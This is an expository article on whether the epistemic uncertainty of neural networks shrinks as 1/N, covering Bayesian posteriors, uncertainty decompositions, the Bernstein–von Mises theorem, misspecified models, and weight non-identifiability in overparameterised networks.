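# Does a neural network's epistemic uncertainty shrink as 1/N? Theory, measurements and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

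## Epistemic uncertainty and how it is measured

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model of the data is right. Statisticians distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, the part that would remain even if the right model were known, such as noise in the labels. In the usual account, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

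Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 labelled photographs, then retrains it from scratch on 50,000. The extra data will help very little with a photograph too blurred for anyone to recognise the animal. For a sharp photograph of an unusual breed, the second network should have less epistemic uncertainty than the first. Classical statistics predicts that epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, if the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values always give different predictions. Ten times the photographs should then leave a tenth of the uncertainty. But most neural networks are not identifiable. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) note that the classical guarantee fails for overparameterised networks, which have more parameters (weights)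 than the data can determine, and measure how the uncertainty of these networks changes with N.

The rate matters in practice because engineers want to use estimates of epistemic uncertainty as a warning. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe the aim as a model that answers "I don't know" to a request it cannot handle. For that to work, epistemic uncertainty has to become small on familiar inputs and stay large on unfamiliar ones.

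### Prior, posterior and prediction

Bayesian statistics gives the standard account of what "not knowing which model is right" means. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values θ that expresses belief before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then reweights each value by how well it predicts the training set D:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

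The result is the posterior. To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian does not pick the single best θ. The prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.7 to a model that predicts "cat" with probability 0.9, and probability 0.3 to a model that predicts it with probability 0.4. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

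A set of models that all output 0.75 would give the same average, so the average doesn't show how much the models differ. The posterior contains that information. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that epistemic uncertainty is higher when the posterior is less concentrated. The posterior normally narrows as N grows, which statisticians call contraction, and the 1/N law is a claim about how fast it narrows.

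### Splitting total uncertainty in two

To turn this into a number, most researchers use Shannon entropy. For a distribution p over labels it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

in bits. A certain outcome has entropy 0 and a fair coin has entropy 1. Take M models (the "members" of an ensemble), each with its own prediction p₁, …, p_M for the same input, and let p̄ be their average. Then:

- total uncertainty is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction;
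- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M), the members' own entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

The members' average entropy is used as the aleatoric part because fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left must come from the data. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the members' averaged prediction gives the mutual information between the label and the parameters. This is how much uncertainty about the label would disappear, on average, if we learned which model was correct.

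Variance splits in the same way. Code "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0, and write μ_θ for the probability of "cat" under model θ. The law of total variance states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mu_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose two pairs of networks classify the same photograph. In the first pair, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. In the second pair, both give it 0.5.

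| Members' predictions | Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | variance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both pairs average to 0.5, so their total uncertainty is the same. Learning which network is right would remove about half of that uncertainty in the first pair, where the networks contradict each other, and none in the second, where they agree.

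*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) explains why the two measures agree. It proves that the entropy split and the variance split are the same law of total variance, applied with logarithmic loss for entropy and squared loss for variance. It also shows how the two epistemic parts relate for a yes-or-no label. When the members nearly agree, the mutual information, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is close to the variance of their predictions divided by 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average prediction.

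Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that disagreement among an ensemble's M members can add at most log M to the entropy, which is 1 bit for two members and 2.3 bits for five. An ensemble also gives no signal when all its members make the same confident mistake.

### Where the several predictions come from

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, because the integral runs over millions of weights. Researchers instead produce a few plausible networks and measure how much their predictions differ. This is called ensemble disagreement, and there are five common ways to get it.

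A deep ensemble is the most direct way to measure epistemic uncertainty. The engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compares their outputs. Training takes a lot of compute, so an ensemble usually has five to ten networks. The method also lacks a full Bayesian justification.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. If dropout stays on at prediction time and the same input is run many times, each run uses a slightly different network, so the outputs vary.

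The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how sharply the posterior probability falls as the weights move away from their trained values, and fits a Gaussian of matching width. Each set of weights drawn from that Gaussian gives one prediction.

Variational inference also fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, but it optimises the whole distribution. It adjusts the centre and width until the distribution is as close to the posterior as its simple shape allows. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise from expecting one distribution when outcomes follow another.

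Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk through the space of weights, with rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Given unlimited time, it would sample the true posterior. This is impractical for large networks, so researchers use steps that need less computation or restrict the walk to some of the weights. Rosso and colleagues, for example, sampled only the first one or two layers in some runs and froze the rest at values from earlier training.

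At realistic network sizes, none of the five comes with a guarantee that its spread matches that of the exact posterior.

### Three quantities under one name

Papers on this subject use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean different things. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* notes that some published definitions contradict each other. Three definitions matter most for the 1/N question.

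One measure is the spread of the weights. Swapping two hidden units in a trained network, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A posterior that covers both versions is therefore spread out in weight space even though they agree on every input. More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that many weight settings can lead to one prediction, so the entropy of the weights need not track anything about the predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats this leftover weight uncertainty as a real kind of epistemic uncertainty that measures of predictive spread miss.

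Another is the spread of the predictions, which the entropy and variance formulas measure. Nearly all the experiments on neural networks report some version of this spread.

The last is the distance between the model's prediction and the true distribution of labels, which Alamri and colleagues call grounding. Suppose photographs of some kind are truly ambiguous, half of them cats and half dogs, and every member of an ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Their disagreement is zero, but their KL divergence from the truth is 0.53 bits, the same as the epistemic part in the table above, where the members contradicted each other. Disagreement cannot detect an error that all the members share. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* argues that such shared bias makes the estimates attribute too much of the uncertainty to noise in the data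 and too little to the model.

Users would most like to know how far a model's predictions are from the truth, but they can compute this distance only in simulations, where the true distribution is known. In one such simulation, Alamri and colleagues trained networks on growing samples and averaged the results over 100 runs. With few examples, the networks were overconfident and far from the truth. As N grew, the distance shrank while total predictive uncertainty rose. A rise or fall in uncertainty therefore does not prove that a model has become worse or better.

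In an identifiable model that contains the truth, the three quantities shrink together, so classical statisticians seldom need to separate them. A fourth usage defines "epistemic" as "reducible by more data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this usage can conflict with the mutual information measure.

### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make the best-known criticism of the formulas in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but dispute that the formulas measure what people think they measure.

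Their main complaint is that mutual information measures conflict when it should measure ignorance. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest for a learner who knows nothing about the probability of "cat" and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The formula gives this learner 0.28 bits and assigns the other 0.72 to noise in the data. It gives the maximum of 1 bit to a learner who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and who therefore knows a good deal.

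They also object that the score depends on where the predictions lie as well as on how far apart they are. Two members that predict 0.3 and 0.7 have an epistemic part of 0.12 bits. If both predictions increase by 0.25, to 0.55 and 0.95, the epistemic part rises to 0.17 bits, though the gap between them has not changed.

The objection most relevant to scaling is that the aleatoric part is only an estimate, made by the same members trained on limited data, so a shortage of data distorts it too. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate fell as the data grew, even though the images were no clearer. Some of the uncertainty caused by lack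 of data must therefore have been counted as aleatoric, and an epistemic curve from the same split may have the wrong height and slope. For this reason, Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the two parts should simply add up to the total.

Several groups have replied. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, attribute the problem to the averaged prediction. Mutual information compares each member with the average as if the average were the true model, but the average may not match any plausible model. They instead compare every member with every other and take the mean KL divergence over the pairs. This improves the know-nothing learner's score, raising it from 0.28 to 0.72 bits. But the learner torn between 0 and 1 now gets an infinite score, so conflict still scores higher than ignorance, and by more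 than before.

Variance solves the sliding problem. Alamri and colleagues show that a measure of disagreement stays the same under every such shift only if it comes from a squared loss, as variance does. They think the loss should be chosen first and the measure derived from it, with whatever properties follow, so they don't conclude that variance is the right measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a similar position from decision theory, and would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They read mutual information as an estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and find in simple exact models that this estimate can be far off when N is small. Others want to keep the distinction. Sale and co-workers, in a 2026 paper quoted by Alamri and colleagues, attribute the failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Rosso and colleagues acknowledge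 the criticism but still use the entropy split as a tractable diagnostic.

The choice between these measures matters less for the rate of decline than the dispute suggests. Alamri and colleagues prove bounds for yes-or-no labels that keep the mutual information within constant multiples of the variance, as long as all predictions stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. When members nearly agree, the pairwise score is about twice the mutual information. Constant multiples don't affect the rate of decline, so if one of the three measures falls as 1/N, all of them do. The condition on predictions can fail for very confident classifiers, whose outputs approach 0 and 1 as training data accumulate. Changing the formula also doesn't help if the members are a poor sample of the plausible models.

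### Reading a scaling exponent

A power law in N has the form

$$U(N) = c\,N^{-\gamma}$$

where U is the uncertainty, c a constant and γ (gamma) the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log U = log c − γ log N. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, a power law is therefore a straight line that falls with slope γ. Rosso and colleagues get their exponents this way: they average the uncertainty over a fixed set of test inputs, plot it against N on such axes and fit a line.

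The classical rate is γ = 1. Smaller exponents look harmless on paper and make an enormous difference.

| Exponent γ | Uncertainty left after 10 times more data | Data needed to cut uncertainty to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times more |
| 0.5 | 32% | 100 times more |
| 0.1 | 79% | 10 billion times more |

An exponent of 0 means that adding data has no effect on epistemic uncertainty, and a negative exponent means that uncertainty grows with data. In the cats and dogs example, an exponent of 0.1 would mean that the 45,000 extra photographs removed about a fifth of the epistemic uncertainty.

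The exponent depends on which quantity a paper plots. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so an uncertainty that follows the classical 1/N law has exponent 1 as a variance and 0.5 as a standard deviation. Mutual information behaves like a variance here, so its classical exponent is also 1.

A straight line on a log-log plot is also weaker evidence of a power law than it looks when the range is short. Some of the fits by Rosso and colleagues use networks trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a dataset, a fourfold range. If a quantity equals 1/N plus a constant 0.5, perhaps because the estimator adds noise, it takes the values 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75 at 1, 2 and 4 units of data. Those points lie close to a line with exponent 0.5, so a reader could easily mistake them for a slow power law. At 40 units the fitted line would predict 0.24, while the true value would be 0.53 and almost flat.

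## Why uncertainty shrinks as 1/N in identifiable models

The 1/N law comes from a simple fact about Bayesian updating: independent examples add precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose someone weighs a parcel N times on a scale whose random errors have variance σ², and starts from a Gaussian prior with variance s². Each reading adds 1/σ² to the precision, so the posterior variance of the parcel's weight is

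$$\frac{1}{N/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

The prior counts as k extra readings. The variance is approximately σ²/N once N is much larger than k, but additional readings barely change it while N is much smaller than k. On a log-log plot, the slope at each point corresponds to an exponent of N/(N + k), which is 0.5 when N equals k and 0.91 when N is ten times k. An exponent below 1 in an experiment may therefore mean only that the prior still has a large effect on the variance.

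### The derivation for linear regression

Rosso and colleagues use Bayesian linear regression to show how the same rate arises with many parameters. The model is

$$y = \theta^\top \phi(x) + \varepsilon$$

where φ(x) is a list of P features of the input, θ holds one weight per feature, and ε is Gaussian noise with known variance σ². For a straight line, the features are the constant 1 and x itself, so P = 2. The prior over θ is Gaussian with covariance S₀.

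The posterior is then also Gaussian. Stack the features of the training examples into a matrix Φ with one row per example. The posterior covariance is

$$S_N = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top \Phi}{\sigma^2} + S_0^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

This is the parcel formula again, with matrices in place of numbers. The labels y do not appear in it, so the width of the posterior depends on the training inputs but not on how well the model fits their labels.

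For a new input x, the variance of the predicted label has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\phi(x)^\top S_N\, \phi(x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

To see how the epistemic part changes with N, note that ΦᵀΦ is a sum of N terms, one for each training example. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms approaches its expected value, Σ = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ]. For large N, then, ΦᵀΦ is close to NΣ. The prior's contribution stays fixed and becomes negligible, which leaves

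$$S_N \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The epistemic variance therefore falls as 1/N. The entropy version follows because a Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev). Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the full prediction gives

$$\mathrm{EU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\phi(x)^\top S_N\,\phi(x)}{\sigma^2}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2N}\,\phi(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x)$$

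One line in the appendix by Rosso and colleagues has N in the numerator of this result, which would make uncertainty grow with data. The correct factor is 1/(2N), which agrees with their conclusion that the epistemic part decays as 1/N. The noise variance cancels out because noisier labels make the weights harder to learn but also enlarge the aleatoric part by the same factor.

The last step is to average over inputs from the training distribution. The average of φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is the trace of the P × P identity matrix, or simply P. So

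$$\text{average epistemic uncertainty} \approx \frac{P}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

For a model with ten parameters, the numbers are:

| Quantity, P = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 times |
| Epistemic variance, as a share of the noise variance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 times |
| Epistemic standard deviation, as a share of the noise standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.032 | 3.2 times |

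P/(2N) is an average over inputs. For a straight line whose training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation s, the factor φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) equals 1 + x²/s². It is 1 at the centre of the data, 5 at two standard deviations from the centre and 101 at ten. Uncertainty shrinks as 1/N at every input, but reaching a given uncertainty at ten standard deviations takes about a hundred times as much data as at the centre.

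The result also explains why mutual information is a sensible measure in this setting. The entropy of the posterior over the weights is a constant minus (P/2) ln N. One more example lowers it by (P/2) ln((N + 1)/N), or about P/(2N). The mutual information is therefore the amount of information the next example will provide about the weights. The entropy itself falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in data, 11.5 nats when P = 10, so it does not follow a power law.

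The model's distance from the truth also shrinks as 1/N. Rosso and colleagues split the expected loss on a new example into the entropy of the noise and the KL divergence of the model's prediction from the true distribution. If the true relationship is linear in the features, that divergence averages P/(2N) nats over possible training sets, to leading order. The model's epistemic uncertainty matches this divergence, which is what an engineer would want from a warning signal.

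### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Linear regression is a special case because its posterior is exactly Gaussian. Most models have no such formula, but with enough data their posteriors look Gaussian anyway. As Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) recount in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, the first results of this kind go back to Laplace in 1820. Bernstein and von Mises proved versions in 1917 and 1931, and Lucien Le Cam used their names for the theorem in 1953. In modern form it reads

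$$\sup_B \left|\, \Pi(B \mid D) - \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\theta_N,\ \tfrac{1}{N} I(\theta_0)^{-1}\right)\!(B)\, \right| \to 0$$

Here Π(B | D) is the posterior probability that θ lies in a region B, θ₀ is the true parameter value, and θ̂_N is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the training data most probable. The supremum is the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the Gaussian assign to any one region. As N grows, the posterior becomes indistinguishable from a Gaussian centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by N.

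Fisher information is the curvature of the average log-likelihood around the true parameter:

$$I(\theta_0) = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y \mid \theta)\right]_{\theta=\theta_0}$$

The Fisher information I is large when a small change in θ makes the data much less probable. The theorem is easiest to understand with one parameter. The log posterior is, up to a constant, a sum of N log-likelihood terms plus a single term for the prior. Near its peak, this sum is approximately −½ N I (θ − θ̂)² plus a constant, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/(N I).

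Suppose we estimate the share of a photo archive that shows cats by checking N photographs at random. If the true share θ is 0.3, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), or 4.8. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.014 after 1,000 photographs and 0.0046 after 10,000. Dividing the variance by 2θ(1 − θ), as before, gives a mutual information of about 1/(2N), which is P/(2N) with P = 1, as in linear regression. The same average holds for other models under conditions slightly stronger than the theorem's. The Fisher information determines both the width of the posterior and how far a given change in the weights moves the predictions. These two effects cancel, so the average depends on the model only through its number of parameters.

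### What the conditions do

*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) sets out the usual conditions. They amount to five requirements, each of which prevents a particular failure.

Some parameter value θ₀ in the model family must reproduce the true distribution exactly. The posterior then has the right centre and the right width. Its width depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is guaranteed to match how much the estimate actually varies between training sets only if the model is correct.

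The parameter must be identifiable. Formally, for any distance ε, a statistical test must be able to distinguish θ₀ from all values more than ε away, with error probabilities that go to zero as N grows. Otherwise the posterior may keep some of its mass on distant values however large N gets. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that such tests exist if the set of possible parameters is closed and bounded, a single value fits best, and the likelihood ratios vary continuously with the parameter.

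The Fisher information must be invertible, which means that the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction. In linear regression, the Fisher information per observation is Σ/σ², where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the features and σ² is the noise variance. If the same feature is entered twice, Σ has no inverse. The data then determine the sum of the two weights, but their difference keeps its prior variance however much data is collected. Neural networks also have singular Fisher information, so they need a different theory.

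A model can be identifiable without having an invertible Fisher information matrix. For example, a model whose predicted mean is θ³ gives a different prediction for every θ, but its Fisher information is zero at θ = 0. If the true value of θ is 0, the standard deviation of θ falls only as N^(−1/6), although the standard deviation of the prediction θ³ still falls as 1/√N.

The 1/N rate requires the number of parameters P to stay fixed as N grows. If P grows by one for every hundred examples, the average uncertainty, P/(2N), stays at 0.005 nats. The derivation also needs many examples per parameter, because with fewer examples than features, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse and the prior never becomes negligible. Bochkina notes that statisticians have extended the theorem to some models in which P grows with N.

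Finally, the prior density must be continuous and positive around the true parameter θ₀. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a region with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever data are observed. If the prior meets this condition, its exact shape stops mattering as N grows, because the prior contributes one fixed term to the log posterior while the data contribute N.

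The simple 1/N form also assumes that the examples are independent. If a dataset contains ten copies of each of 1,000 photographs and N is counted as 10,000, the formula gives a tenth of the uncertainty it gives for the originals, although the copies add no information.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the usual smoothness assumptions for models in which the log-likelihood and the logarithm of the prior are both concave. A concave log-likelihood has no separate peaks, so positive curvature at the best-fitting value guarantees identifiability. Linear and logistic regression have concave log-likelihoods, but neural networks with hidden layers generally don't, so the result generally doesn't apply to them.

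### Standard deviations fall more slowly than variances

Kleijn and van der Vaart write that the posterior converges at rate 1/√N, while Rosso and colleagues give a contraction rate of 1/N. Both describe the same contraction, but 1/√N is the rate for distances and 1/N is the rate for variances and mutual information. In terms of distance, a ball around θ₀ whose radius shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√N contains nearly all of the posterior's mass.

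It is easy to attach the wrong rate to a quantity. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study software agents that earn a bonus for trying actions whose outcomes would teach them something about their environment. The bonus is the information gain, which on average is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. They model the environment with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that has no fixed number of parameters. For an unknown function of d variables with smoothness α, they state that the bonus falls as

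$$N^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

This is the standard rate for the distance between the estimated function and the true one. Information gain behaves like the square of that distance, so its exponent should be twice as large. We can check this with a very smooth function, where d/α is close to 0. The published exponent is then close to 0.5, but the derivation for linear regression gives information gain an exponent of 1. Caron and colleagues also compare their rate with older bonuses that fall as 1/√N in the number of visits to a state. Those bonuses are proportional to a standard deviation, so the comparison mixes the scale of a distance with that of its square.

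The corrected formula is still useful for models without a fixed P. If d/α = 2, as for a function of four variables with smoothness 2, the variance falls as N^(-0.5). The variance can therefore fall slowly even when the model is correct and the posterior is exact, because there is always finer detail in the function left to learn.

### When the true model is outside the family

Real data rarely come from any member of the model family. Suppose the data follow y = x² plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we fit a straight line with the noise level known. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. As N grows, the posterior concentrates on this line, with an epistemic variance of 0.01 × (1 + 3x²)/N. At x = 0 the line predicts 1/3, but the true average is 0.

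| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic standard deviation at x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Actual error at x = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Error divided by standard deviation | 33 | 333 |
| Average mutual information (nats) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average KL divergence from the truth (nats) | about 4.4 | about 4.4 |

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as 1/N while the error stays the same. The uncertainty calculation could not have revealed the problem, because the posterior covariance of linear regression does not depend on the labels. Data from a true straight line at the same inputs would have given the same uncertainty.

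Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that this happens in general. Let p₀ be the true distribution and let θ\* be the parameter value whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from it:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Under conditions close to the classical ones, with θ\* in place of θ₀, the posterior again approaches a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate. Its covariance is V⁻¹/N, where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ\*. The posterior therefore narrows at the same rate as before around the model's best approximation to the truth, even if that approximation is poor. Their proof requires that θ\* be unique, that V be invertible and that the prior have positive density near θ\*. A more flexible model has the same problem if it still cannot represent the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and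 van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior of a model with infinitely many parameters also concentrates near the points closest to the truth among those its prior allows.

The width of the posterior can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about θ\*. In an example from the 2012 paper, the model assumes that measurements have variance 1 around an unknown mean, while their true variance is σ². The posterior standard deviation is 1/√N whatever σ is, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is σ/√N. If σ is 3, a 95% posterior interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If σ is 1/3, it almost always does, but the interval is three times wider than necessary. Statisticians can correct the width with the sandwich covariance, a formula that uses the observed scatter of the data as well as the curvature. In the curve example, this would give a more accurate margin of error for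 the height of the best flat line, but the prediction at x = 0 would still be off by 0.33.

Letting the model estimate the noise level doesn't solve the problem either. In the curve example, the estimated noise variance rises from 0.01 to about 0.099, because the model counts the gap between the line and the curve as aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part still falls as 1/N. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman show the same effect for a deep ensemble in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They generated data from a function that was hard to learn but almost noise-free on one side, and easy to learn but noisy on the other. On the hard side, the ensemble failed to learn the true function, overestimated the noise and gave a low epistemic estimate.

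Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman point out that regularisation (pressure towards simpler functions during training) and finite data systematically pull trained networks away from the truth, even when the networks are large enough to represent almost any function. They accept that this flexibility removes the error due to a limited family of functions. However, networks can also be too small for their task, as some language models are for their training text.

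A wrong model family can also keep the posterior from narrowing steadily around one answer. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Both values are equally wrong, so θ\* is not unique. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the log odds are typically about 40 away from zero. The posterior is then almost certain of one of the two values, and chance determines which.

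In other cases the posterior concentrates on a mixture of several models in the family instead of the best single model, θ\*. Bochkina describes simulations in which this happens, where the best mixture fits the truth better than any single model does. Ensemble disagreement could then remain however much data is added, so a curve that flattens out above zero doesn't prove that the model needs more data.

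Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, conclude that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are correct. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, instead define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the model's expected loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. For the straight line at x = 0, the excess squared loss is 0.33², or 0.11, and it stays there as N grows. To estimate excess risk, they train a second model to predict the first model's errors and then subtract an estimate of the noise. This can detect a wrong model family, but it needs examples on which the errors are visible. Without a good noise estimate, it gives only an upper bound on the excess risk.

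*Can we trust our models?* (2026) defends the usual estimates against Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman. It proves that if a model is "epistemically calibrated", the spread of its predictions cannot encode bias, and argues that such a model can be trusted locally. The two papers partly disagree about what bias means. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman compare the prediction for each input with the truth for that input, whereas the reply averages over inputs that receive the same prediction. With unlimited data, for example, the straight line predicts 1/3 for every input. The average label is also 1/3, so the averaged comparison finds no bias, even though the prediction at x = 1 is too low by 0.67.

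## Theory for networks whose weights cannot be identified

Neural networks are not identifiable because many different settings of their weights compute the same function. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. With h hidden neurons it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} b_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j^\top x)$$

where a_j holds the weights into neuron j, b_j is the weight out of it, and ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. At least three kinds of change to the weights leave f the same at every input.

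One reason the weights cannot be identified is that hidden neurons can be reordered, as in the earlier example of swapping two of them. Ten different neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each order is a separate weight setting for the same function.

Each neuron can be rescaled separately. Doubling a_j doubles the neuron's output, and halving b_j cancels the change. The same holds for any positive factor, so each neuron has a continuous curve of equivalent settings.

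A neuron can be split when the network has more neurons than the function needs. For example, a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 2, computes 4 ReLU(x). It can be split into a neuron with both weights equal to 1, which computes ReLU(x), and a neuron with both weights equal to √3, which computes 3 ReLU(x). The squared weights add up to 8 before and after the split, so a Gaussian prior gives both versions the same density.

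### Weights that stay uncertain with unlimited data

Consider a network with a single neuron and a single input. The true function is ReLU(x), and both weights have a standard Gaussian prior. The data reveal that the product ab is 1, but they contain no information about a or b alone. As N grows, the posterior of a approaches the density

$$p(a) \propto \frac{1}{a}\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2 + 1/a^2}{2}\right), \qquad a > 0$$

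This density has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.48, and more data will not narrow it. Yet every draw from it predicts ReLU(x) exactly, because b is always 1/a.

David Rügamer works out what happens with splitting in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. If k neurons share the work of one true neuron with weights a\* and b\*, then neuron m in the group has weights

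$$a_m = \sqrt{c_m}\,a^*, \qquad b_m = \sqrt{c_m}\,b^*, \qquad c_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{k} c_m = 1$$

The splitting coefficient c_m is the neuron's share of its group's work. For a network with p inputs and a Gaussian prior, Rügamer concludes that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for fractions that sum to one, with parameter (p + 1)/2. This distribution does not depend on N, so more data does not narrow it. With five inputs and two neurons in the group, each neuron's share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

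Rügamer tested this on data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. The fitted networks had 5 to 40 hidden neurons, and N ranged from 64 to 16,384. In groups of 2 to 14 neurons, the shares in the sampled networks closely matched the Dirichlet distribution. In the networks with five hidden neurons, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as N grew, while the predictions converged to the true function.

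A Gaussian prior favours the balanced setting, in which the weights into and out of a neuron have equal size, but this effect has a fixed strength that does not grow with the data. The exact posterior therefore stays spread along the rescaling curve, as the one-neuron calculation shows. Rügamer argues instead that the prior removes the rescaling freedom, so that the posterior of a network with no surplus neurons collapses to isolated points, one for each ordering. This is correct for where training with a weight penalty ends up, but not for the exact posterior. In Rügamer's experiments the variance within a single ordering did vanish, possibly because the sampling runs started at the penalised optimum and did not move far from it.

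If the posterior concentrates on weight settings that all compute the same function, the variance of the prediction at any given input goes to zero, even if the weights remain spread out. A sampler that stays in one ordering of the neurons therefore misses most of the weight posterior, but its predictions are unaffected. The remaining variance in the weights does cause problems for methods that use the weights directly. For example, some continual learning methods limit how much the weights that seem important for earlier tasks can change. Rügamer found that the remaining variance distorted these importance estimates and made the limits too tight.

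Rügamer's analysis assumes that the posterior concentrates on one function, and it doesn't give the rate at which the variance shrinks. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer. An older and more general theory gives the rate.

### Singular learning theory

Statisticians call a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, which include nearly all neural networks. Classical theory uses the curvature of the loss around the best weights, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the volume of weight space where the loss is close to its minimum.

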